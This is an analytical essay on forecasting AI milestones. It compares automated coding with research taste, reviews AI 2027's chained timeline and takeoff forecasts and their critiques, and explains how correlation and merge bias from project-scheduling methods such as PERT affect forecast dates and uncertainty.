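Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for faults the human experts later named, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Within research taste, AI seems much further along in forming hypotheses than in knowing when an experiment has settled them.

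Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results. Their median estimate for the chance of at least a weak accept was 30%, but nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. So even people who study AI agents closely underestimated the agents' engineering ability in mid-2026, and the gap between the two skills was wider than they thought.

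Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question themselves. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, failed in similar ways. A harder objection is that the study set a lower standard for coding than for research. Getting experiments to run is well short of replacing a company's whole coding staff, while a NeurIPS paper is a demanding test of research. The result fits the expected order, with neither the coding nor the research milestone yet reached. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at AI companies needs this open-ended judgement, as opposed to improving a number that a computer can check. If most of it is improving such numbers, AI could speed up research a great deal while still failing their test.

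### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI has produced research before mastering some easier parts of a mathematician's work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science.

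Mathematicians haven't confirmed most of the results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one had also undermined the other two. The withdrawals left 719 in the collection, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI revised fourteen others. OpenAI credits its own audit with catching the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

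At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean check also leaves open whether the code matches the written paper and whether the theorem is as strong as claimed. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that a later OpenAI result in mathematical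 physics proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes.

If at least the formally checked results are mostly new and correct, AI was proving research-level theorems in the same year that it failed to write an acceptable machine-learning paper. It would also have learned to prove such theorems before it could reliably explain them, although most people would have guessed that explaining was easier to automate. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them had a stranger sent them. A human mathematician who can solve famous problems can normally also explain the solutions to colleagues.

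The most likely reason is that a proof can be checked. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study misjudged whether their evidence was good enough, while a mathematician working in Lean can leave that judgment to the computer. Solving a given problem also takes less taste than finding one worth solving, so it matters who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions and suspect that the model generated them. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. The manuscripts are evidence against the broader idea that research comes last in every field, but they don't reverse the expected order of coding and AI research.

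### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

AI 2027 made dated predictions about several quantities, so its record shows which ones moved faster or slower than others relative to the forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, but the scenario had a leading company reaching that level by June. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were further behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%, and it was still only 81% at the end of the year. This is a small reversal of the predicted order, because revenue reached its predicted level before the benchmark score, which should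 have come months earlier.

Time horizons were either on schedule or well behind, depending on the comparison. They advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

The research speed-up was also behind, mainly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the starting point. METR had run an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the forecasters concluded that they had overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario. Time horizons had lengthened without the speed-up that the scenario had paired with them. In a chained forecast, this discrepancy matters most, because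 the speed-up shortens the gaps between later milestones.

None of the graded predictions was a main milestone such as the superhuman coder, so the exercise couldn't test the order of those milestones, but it did produce new dates for them. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Stretching the whole scenario by a single factor necessarily keeps the milestones in the same order, even though parts of the scenario had progressed at different speeds.

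AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.8. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if METR is right, the research speed-up has nearly caught up with the scenario after a year among the predictions furthest behind.

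## The AI 2027 forecasts as chains of milestones

Two chained forecasts accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The first dates the arrival of a superhuman coder, and the second dates the steps from there to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replaced both with a single new model on 31 December 2025, so their dates are no longer current. They are still the most explicit examples of chaining, because every milestone has a written definition and every gap between milestones has a numerical estimate.

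### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one extends the trend in time horizons until they are long enough for the job. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", is a chain of milestones. Lifland gave the chain significantly more weight because it estimates the main obstacles one by one, while the simpler method has to account for all of them by requiring a longer time horizon.

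The chain starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of tasks in AI research engineering, such as writing a script to train a model or making code run faster. People who spent eight hours on a task had a median score of 0.66, and in early 2025 the best AI scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic count the benchmark as saturated once an AI averages 1.5, which they think is about what the best human would score, without costing more than a person. The S-shaped curve they fitted to the record scores reaches 1.5 in 2026.

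RE-Bench is easier than real engineering because its tasks involve little code, don't require knowledge of a company's own systems, and let an AI check its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore put seven gaps between saturation and the superhuman coder. The table gives the median estimates in months, with Lifland's 80% intervals in brackets. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

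| Gap | What the AI must now also do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete software projects that take a person about a month, given clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work on code that runs to more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Manage with a vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
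| Parallel projects | Handle several projects whose code interacts | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times more agents than there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch.

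Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the time-horizon gap and the cost-and-speed gap than for the other gaps. Lifland expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have a time horizon of roughly two and a half hours at 80% reliability. The first milestone refers to month-long projects, but his range for it centres on about 90 hours of work. Getting from two and a half hours to 90 takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling. The full simulation, which lets the doubling time change along the way, gives 18 months.

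To estimate the delay from missing feedback, Lifland multiplied three guesses. RE-Bench lets an AI make many attempts and keep the one with the best score, and he guessed that losing this option would set progress back 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because a job with no clear measure of success is even harder. He then kept only 10–50% of the result, guessing that an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have solved 50–90% of the problem. He had OpenAI's o3-mini do the arithmetic and accepted its answer, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed roughly right.

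All these figures are months of progress at the pace of 2024. To convert them into calendar time, the simulation speeds up research as AI moves along the chain. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. They attributed half of AI progress to growth in computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up in this model.

In Lifland's simulation, the median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. The scenario's date, March 2027, is well before Lifland's median but falls in the most likely year in his results. Chains of milestones often have a median later than the most likely date, because no gap between milestones can be shorter than zero but any of them could last for years. In the podcast interview *Eli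 Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's writers tried to describe what they thought was most likely on the main points, and that one could debate whether this means the median or the mode.

### What happens to a skill that arrives early

Adding the gaps makes sense only because Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone as the previous one plus another requirement, in the form "Same as above, but…". Each milestone is therefore strictly harder than the last, so an AI has to pass them in order and the gaps can't overlap. The time horizon is a partial exception. It keeps growing after its own milestone, from about one month to a guessed six, because people also take longer to do the harder tasks.

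Suppose AI learns to work from vague descriptions before it can handle large codebases. It hasn't yet passed the missing-feedback milestone, because that milestone also requires handling large codebases. It passes the milestone as soon as it can handle them, so the missing-feedback gap is zero.

An example with invented dates shows why this doesn't distort the total. Suppose AI masters large codebases in month 10, vague descriptions in month 4 and parallel projects in month 12. In Lifland and Jurkovic's order, the gaps are 10, 0 and 2 months. If vague descriptions came first in the chain, the gaps would be 4, 6 and 2 months. Both chains end in month 12, when AI acquires the last skill. But a forecaster who estimated how long each skill would take from scratch and added the estimates would get 26 months.

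Each gap should therefore include only the work that remains once AI has passed the previous milestone. Lifland tried to estimate gaps this way, as in his deduction for missing feedback. He also made the parallel-projects gap short because an AI that can do very long tasks on large codebases would already have most of the skills it needs. However, the remaining work depends on how AI reached the previous milestone. FutureSearch's forecasters expected an AI at that stage to be good at planning, but warned that if it had got there without strong planning, planning could become the main bottleneck. An AI could meet a milestone's definition on schedule and still leave much more work for the next gap than the forecaster assumed.

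The simulation also never produces a gap of exactly zero. It draws most gaps from lognormal distributions, whose values are always above zero. On Lifland's numbers, there is only about a 2% chance that the missing-feedback gap takes less than a week. If he thought AI might well learn to work without feedback before it could handle large codebases, he would need to add a separate chance of a zero gap.

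An early skill affects the rest of the chain in another way, because the draws are positively correlated, with a coefficient of 0.7. Suppose the engineering-complexity gap takes half a month, Lifland's 10th percentile, instead of three months. A forecaster who applied the same correlation would then cut the median for missing feedback from six months to about one and a half. That is sensible if AI crossed the first gap quickly because its general ability was growing fast, but not if a company had simply trained its AI heavily on large codebases, since that training might do little to help it work from vague descriptions. The correlation also widens the range for the total, since long gaps tend to occur together rather than be offset by short ones.

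The research speed-up has a similar limitation, because in the simulation it depends on the share of the total distance AI has covered, regardless of which skills AI has gained. An AI that could manage several interacting projects unusually early might already be very useful to researchers, but in the simulation that ability wouldn't speed up research until the AI had passed the earlier milestones.

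### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland continues the chain. It starts in March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario, rather than at the median of the first chain. The dates in the table are therefore conditional on that arrival date. For each gap, they first estimated how long a fixed number of human researchers, with a fixed supply of computing power and no help from AI, would need to close it.

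| Milestone | Research speed-up | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Projected date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5–10), but a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027, by assumption |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3–380) | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) |
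| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) |

On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional in every kind of intellectual work. The median estimates of how long the three steps would take if only humans did the research add up to 118 years, but in the forecast they take about thirteen months.

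The compression comes from the speed-ups. Between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, the speed-up climbs from 5 to 25. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, then

calendar years = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where H is the number of human-only years, a is the speed-up at the start of the gap and b is the speed-up at the end. With a = 5 and b = 25, four human-only years take 0.40 calendar years, or nearly five months. The average speed-up over the gap is about ten. The 15% chance of a zero gap lowers the overall median from 4 human-only years to about 3.3, which take 0.33 calendar years. That is the four months between March and July 2027. The same formula turns 19 years into 0.30 and 95 years into 0.16, matching the simulation's medians.

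Adding those three calendar gaps to March 2027 gives about December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the scenario. The simulation's median is four months later because adding the medians of skewed distributions doesn't generally give the median of their total. In some runs one gap is extremely long, and no other gap can be short enough to offset it.

Without help from AI, people would need longer to reach each successive milestone, because research gets harder as they use up the easier ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI's research ability improves by the same factor each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. They suppose that it takes about ten years' worth of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher and five more to reach the superhuman researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next jump in ability is twice as large by definition,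 so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. It must therefore rise from 15 years of research to almost 34, which takes about 19 more years.

This makes the later gaps very sensitive to the earlier ones. If the step from the median researcher to the superhuman researcher takes ten years instead of five, the next gap is 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland also set a correlation of 0.8 between the length of the median-to-superhuman step and the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. If AI already has good research taste when it becomes a superhuman coder, both gaps tend to be short, and superintelligence comes much sooner.

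The speed-ups also depend on a good deal of guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman researcher's speed-up in three ways. Multiplying a list of separate improvements gave 417, which they thought was too high. Two methods that relied mostly on surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. To get to 250 for the superintelligent researcher, they reused the factor of 3.25 from their survey of friends, which compares the best researchers' choice of experiments with the median researchers'. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps beyond the superhuman one, and 3.25 squared is about ten.

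The simulation treats these speed-ups as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. If the first two were 2.5 and 12.5 instead of 5 and 25, the first gap would take twice as long. The intervals in the table leave out that uncertainty and also growth in computing power, which would make progress faster. Four forecasters at FutureSearch put the first gap at 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure, with a 90th percentile of 2.1 years.

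### The 15% chance of a zero gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four situations that could hold when the first superhuman coder arrives. In the first, to which they give a 15% chance, the coder is already a superhuman researcher or very close to one. They suggest this could happen because of Moravec's paradox, because engineers and scientists may share habits, or because what an AI learns from coding might carry over to research without further training.

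In the second situation (25%), the coder lacks some research skills because nobody trained it in them, and teaching it those skills needs no more computing power than training the coder did. Researchers without AI help would take about two years to do this, mostly to build and test the training tasks. The third situation (30%) is similar, but the training needs far more computing power, perhaps because the AI has to practise on large projects that would take a research team years. People would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and all of the work would take about five years.

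In the last case (30%), the coder's basic design is inadequate. Perhaps a scientist has to learn from much less data than an engineer does, or the training method works only when a computer can score the result. Solving this would require new science, and Kokotajlo and Lifland again guessed about five years. They then replaced the three non-zero cases with a single smooth distribution whose median is four years. This shortens the long tail somewhat, since the smooth distribution's 90th percentile is 10 years, compared with nearly 13 when the three cases are combined directly.

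The 15% is the only part of the chain that accounts for AI mastering research skills before coding. The forecast starts when the superhuman coder arrives, so it is the same whether AI has had excellent research taste for three weeks or three years by then. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves argue that an AI with superb taste could more than double the pace of research even if people still did all the implementation. The chain omits this speed-up because the first one it includes comes from automated coding.

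The companion forecasts differ somewhat on how good the first superhuman coder's research taste would be. In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. In a footnote to the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic project roughly the 80th percentile, with a 20% chance that the coder is already at least as good as the best AI researcher. The takeoff forecast reflects Kokotajlo's views more than Lifland's, which may explain the difference. The second chain begins with the system that the first ends with, so anyone joining them has to choose one description of it. A coder with the higher level of taste would leave a shorter gap to the next milestone.

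The gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher also depends on when the coder arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles that would prevent a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also prevent a superhuman coder that year. If so, a coder that arrives that early is a sign that few hard obstacles remain. If the coder took until 2032, that would suggest AI research was harder than they thought, and adding the same four months would probably be too optimistic.

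### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. The critique does not cover the takeoff forecast, and most of it concerns the simpler method, but several objections apply to the chain of milestones.

First, the simulation uses ranges of dates that the forecasters chose themselves, not the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic drew through the RE-Bench scores. The curve implied saturation between early 2026 and early 2027. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. *Timelines Forecast* lists these ranges, but readers could easily assume that they came from the curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by a reader who admired titotal's critique but disagreed with some of its conclusions, lists this mismatch among titotal's findings.

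Mowshowitz argues in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that a forecaster can reasonably start from a calculation and then adjust the answer, though he found Jurkovic's dates unreasonably early. Lifland also defended using judgement and agreed that the website should have explained it better. The adjustment seems reasonable, since the curve depends on a guess about the highest possible score and ignores other evidence. But the dates of all the later milestones depend on this first one, so the data behind the chain are weaker than the graph suggests.

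A related problem is that the forecasters made new guesses about what AI's time horizon would be at saturation, how fast it would be doubling and how much AI would be speeding up research. titotal saw little basis for these numbers and thought the calculation should start from the present. Mowshowitz suggested running the model forward to saturation instead, while noting that the time horizon should depend on how quickly RE-Bench scores had risen. If AI saturates the benchmark two years late, for instance, it probably won't have the same time horizon and doubling time as if it had saturated it on schedule. In their full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accept that there were problems with how they combined these two parts of the chain.

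titotal objected to the remaining gaps because they are direct guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He would probably take the later steps out of the final calculation and use them only to guide his intuition, although he doubted that they made much difference to the main results. The forecasters don't claim to have measured the gaps. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to both forecasts saying that they rely substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

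In the critique, titotal also argues that the model has too many adjustable numbers for so little data. METR's record of time horizons had only eleven points at the time, and titotal drew several curves that fit them about equally well but gave completely different dates for the superhuman coder. The forecasters' *Response* agrees that many different lines fit the data and praises this part of the critique. The problem is worse for the chain than for the simpler method, because past time horizons provide at least some check on the first gap but none on how long it would take to get from an AI that can handle large codebases to one that can manage without feedback.

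titotal's most concrete discovery was a bug in the way research speeds up along the chain. Suppose the speed-up is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The forecasters meant the extra speed, which is the part above 1, to grow by a constant percentage, so halfway along the speed-up should have been 1.87. The code applied the percentage to the whole figure and got 3.06. AI therefore received too much help in the middle of the chain, and correcting the mistake moved the median for the superhuman coder about nine months later.

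Together with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones the forecasters made themselves, this moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland had already revised the chain in May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson, moving its median from December 2028 to March 2030.

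The forecasters reject titotal's verdict that the model was bad. They argue that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is a fair defence of publishing the numbers, though a median that moves by more than two years after corrections can't support a precise date. Estimating each gap separately also has an advantage that Mowshowitz's simpler approach would partly lose. If AI learns to work without feedback before it can handle large codebases, a forecaster with a chain of milestones can find the wrong estimate and change it, while a forecaster with only a single trend in time horizons would have no obvious way to use that information.

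## How the final date and its uncertainty change when the order is not fixed

A chained forecast calculates its final date by adding the times estimated for each milestone. This is correct when each piece of work has to wait for the previous one, but AI companies work on coding and research taste at the same time. Either skill could be ready first, and AI can do the whole job only when the later one is ready. Adding the times can therefore make the forecast wrong by years, even if the estimate for each skill is good.

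### Sums, maximums and minimums

Suppose AI companies need two more years to automate coding and three to automate research taste. If they can't start on research taste until coding is finished, AI research is fully automated in five years, the sum of the two times. If they work on both from today and full automation requires both, it takes three years, the maximum. If they work on both but either one is enough, it takes two years, the minimum.

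A researcher's job needs both skills, so the minimum doesn't fit coding and taste. It does fit rival routes to the same goal. One company might extend today's language models while another tries a new design that learns from far less data, and whichever succeeds first sets the date. A forecast can also combine the forms. If C is the date for coding, T is the date for taste, and R is the date when a new design would supply both skills at once, then

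date of full automation = min(max(C, T), R)

If C is 2028, T is 2032 and R is 2030, the date is 2030. It would still be 2030 if coding were automated a year sooner or if taste were delayed by another year.

A forecaster can still write a maximum as a chain. Leaving the new design aside,

max(C, T) = C + max(0, T − C)

The second term is the gap after coding, which is zero unless taste comes later. This chain gives the right date as long as the forecaster recalculates the gap for each pair of dates. It fails when she estimates a typical gap once and adds it to every coding date.

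### Two skills that can arrive in either order

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Coding arrives in year 1, 2 or 3, and research taste in year 2, 3 or 4. Each skill's three dates are equally likely, and the two skills arrive independently. Full automation of AI research needs both, so each cell of the table shows the later date.

| | Taste in year 2 | Taste in year 3 | Taste in year 4 | Mean gap after coding |
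|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 years |
| Coding in year 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 year |
| Coding in year 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | a third of a year |

The nine dates add up to 28, so their mean is 28/9, or 3.11. Coding arrives in year 2 on average, so the mean gap is 1.11 years. Adding the mean gap to the mean date for coding therefore gives the correct mean final date.

Once some milestone dates are known, adding the same gap to the coding date makes the forecast react too strongly to whether coding is early or late. Suppose taste arrives in year 2 and coding hasn't arrived yet. Coding must then come in year 3, and full automation comes with it. Adding the usual gap to year 3 gives 4.11, which is later than any date in the table. If coding instead arrives in year 1, the same method gives 2.11, although the mean date in that row is 3.

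Whether coding arrives in year 1 or year 2 makes no difference to the mean date for full automation, because taste never arrives before year 2. The arrival of taste is much more informative, so a forecaster using a chained forecast that starts with coding would be watching the wrong skill. If taste arrives in year 2, the mean date falls to 2.33, and if it arrives in year 3 or 4, it determines the date.

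The fixed gap also distorts the uncertainty. The standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically lie from their mean, is 0.74 years for the nine dates in the table. If the forecaster works out the whole range of possible gaps correctly (zero to three years) but draws the gap independently of the coding date, as a simple simulation might, the mean is still 3.11, but the standard deviation rises to 1.29 years. Her simulation gives an 11% chance of full automation in year 1 and a 15% chance in year 5 or 6, although full automation is impossible in any of those years.

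They appear because the simulation pairs early coding with short gaps and late coding with long ones. In the table, a late coding date leaves less time to wait for taste, so the coding date and the gap have a correlation of about −0.68 and partly cancel out when added. The gap therefore depends on the coding date even though the dates for the two skills are independent.

### When one difficulty delays everything

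Assuming that steps are independent can also make the spread too small. Suppose work on taste can't start until AI has automated coding, and each step is equally likely to take one, two or three years. If the two times are independent, the total has a mean of four years and a standard deviation of 1.15 years. But both steps may depend on the same unsolved problem, so that they always take the same time as each other. The mean is still four years, but the standard deviation rises to 1.63 years, and the chance of the longest possible total, six years, rises from 11% to 33%.

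A forecaster can tell which way the error goes by asking how much a one-year delay to coding would move her date for taste. If the answer is exactly a year, the gap stays the same, and she can treat it as independent of the coding date. If the answer is less than a year, the gap shrinks as coding is delayed, and assuming independence overstates the spread. This happens in the table of nine dates, where a delay to coding doesn't move taste at all. If the answer is more than a year, the gap grows, and assuming independence understates the spread. This happens in the example with the shared problem, where each extra year for coding delays taste by two.

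Both patterns appear in Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 takeoff forecast. They expect an AI equal to the company's median researcher shortly before the superhuman coder, and the superhuman AI researcher some years of human work after it. If the coder has unusually good taste when it arrives, the median-level AI must have appeared well before it, and the superhuman researcher will follow soon after. The longer the gap before the coder, the shorter the gap after it, so they call the two gaps anti-correlated. They therefore estimate the whole distance from median to superhuman researcher directly, at 1 to 25 years of human work, instead of adding the two gaps as if they were unrelated.

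Lifland and Jurkovic chose positive correlation for the seven gaps in their chain because the difficulties of acquiring the various skills are probably related. Positive correlation adds more uncertainty to the total when there are more gaps. Suppose seven gaps last a year each on average, each with a standard deviation of six months. The total has a standard deviation of 1.3 years if the gaps are independent, and 3.0 years if every pair has a correlation of 0.7, as in their chain.

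People often combine ranges by adding up the low ends and adding up the high ends. For Lifland's seven gaps, this gives about six months to 25 years of progress at the 2024 pace. That would be the correct 80% interval only if a single cause determined all seven gaps, so that when one was at its 10th percentile, the others were too. If the gaps are less closely linked, a total of six months is much less likely, because all seven would have to be short partly by coincidence.

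The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, has the same concern about cost estimates. Its *Correlation between Cost Elements* tells analysts never to ignore correlation, because leaving it out makes the range too narrow and gives them false confidence. It also says that, instead of guessing a coefficient for every pair, analysts can list the risks and assign each one to everything it would affect. In an AGI forecast, a shortage of chips would delay both coding and taste, whereas a failure to find a good way of scoring research judgement would delay only taste. A simulation that draws those two events separately will produce suitable correlations without anyone choosing a coefficient such as 0.7.

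Records of ordinary projects suggest that shared causes are common. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) models each activity's duration as its own random time multiplied by a factor that is the same for the whole project. The factor might reflect how productive the team is, or how optimistic its planners were. If activity times were independent, the percentage uncertainty about the total would shrink towards zero as the number of activities grew. With a shared factor, it can't fall below the percentage uncertainty about that factor, however many activities the work is divided into. Breaking the path to AGI into more milestones therefore doesn't make the final date more certain if the same mistake affects all of them.

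Trietsch and Baker tested whether activity times were independent in a family of five real projects. For each project, they calculated the probability, assuming independence, that the total activity time would be no more than it actually was, and got 0.09%, 0.71%, 39%, 83% and 99.7%. Three of the five totals should each have had only about a 2% chance of being so extreme, so the assumed spread was clearly too small.

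In a second family of nine projects, eight would have missed deadlines that they should have had a 90% chance of meeting, mainly because the original estimates were too optimistic and only partly because of the independence assumption. When Trietsch and Baker corrected each project's estimates using the other projects in the family, eight of the nine met their deadlines. AGI forecasters can make only a rough version of this correction, since their record covers only early milestones and AGI will arrive only once. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it stretched AI 2027's remaining dates by a single factor, which assumes that whatever slowed the first year will slow all later steps equally.

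### Merge bias

Instead of adding times, a forecaster might use the date of the skill she expects to come last as her date for AGI. If she expects research taste in 2030 and every other skill sooner, she forecasts AGI in 2030. This is usually too early, because one of the other skills might arrive even later. Project planners call this error merge bias because it arises where parallel lines of work merge.

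A team from the US Navy and the consultancy Booz, Allen and Hamilton published PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, in 1959 for scheduling the Polaris missile programme. For each activity, a planner estimates an optimistic time O, a most likely time L and a pessimistic time P. PERT takes (O + 4L + P)/6 as the mean and (P − O)/6 as the standard deviation. It then finds the critical path, the sequence of activities with the longest total mean time, and uses that path's mean and variance for the whole project, ignoring all other paths.

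Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, explains the mistake with dice. If a path takes as many days as a die shows, it takes 3.5 days on average. Two such paths in parallel take as long as the higher of two dice, which averages about 4.5 days, and ten take as long as the highest of ten, about 5.8 days. The results also cluster closer to six as paths are added, so their spread shrinks. PERT would give 3.5 days in every case. Its inventors acknowledged in their original paper that the estimated times are always too small.

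The US Air Force found consistent errors in PERT forecasts and commissioned the RAND Corporation to investigate. MacCrimmon and Ryavec published the mathematics in 1964 in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, they found that PERT makes the mean too early and the variance too large unless one path is clearly longer than the others. Both errors appear in the table of nine dates. PERT would use only taste, which has the later mean, and forecast year 3 with a standard deviation of 0.82 years. The correct mean is year 3.11, with a standard deviation of 0.74 years.

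The bias of 0.11 years is too small to matter much because taste usually comes last. If coding, like taste, were equally likely to arrive in year 2, 3 or 4, the mean final date would be 3.44, and a third skill with the same possible dates would raise it to 3.67. PERT would still give 3. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, report that MacCrimmon and Ryavec found errors of up to 33% in the mean in extreme cases but expected less than 5% or 10% in realistic ones. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project where the bias was very large, and attributes it to parallel paths with similar means and large variances. Forecasts of AI skills often fit that description, because people disagree about which skill will come last and give each one a range of many years.

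The bias is easiest to see in probabilities. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and a third test with the same odds would reduce it to 22%. GAO also describes a delivery milestone for a US Coast Guard ship with 57 tasks leading into it. If each task had a 95% chance of being on time, independently of the rest, the milestone would have a 5% chance of being on time.

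A forecaster who gives each of three skills a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 should give all three together only a 22% chance if they are independent, but up to 60% if one general ability drives them all. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the chance for AI skills probably lies between those figures.

With rival routes, the bias is reversed, because only one route has to succeed. If two routes each have a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2030, the chance that at least one does is 64% if they are independent. A forecaster who considers only the most promising route will therefore predict too late a date on average. But if both routes would fail for the same reason, such as a lack of chips, the second adds little to the overall chance.

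Lifland and Jurkovic avoid merge bias because the work they count in each gap can include work on any skill that turns out late. Adding up the full time for each skill makes the opposite mistake to PERT's and gives year 5 in the example of nine dates.

A simulation can do the arithmetic by drawing a date for every skill, keeping the latest, and repeating this thousands of times. Sullivan and Hayya describe a useful by-product, the criticality index, which is the share of runs in which a given activity lies on the longest path. In the example, taste alone comes last in six of the nine cases, coding alone comes last in one, and they tie in two. Trietsch and Baker consider merge bias a solved problem now that simulation takes little computing time. But a simulation can't supply the correlations or correct optimistic estimates, so a forecaster should spend her effort on those.

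### When the order changes the speed of research

The dates for coding and taste have so far been fixed in advance. But whichever skill arrives first may help people build the other, and one may help more than the other. As an invented example, suppose one skill arrives in year 2 and people without AI help would need four more years to add the other. If coding comes first and makes research five times faster, the four years of work take 0.8 years, and AI can do the whole job at year 2.8. If taste comes first and makes research twice as fast, the same work takes two years, and AI can do the whole job at year 4.

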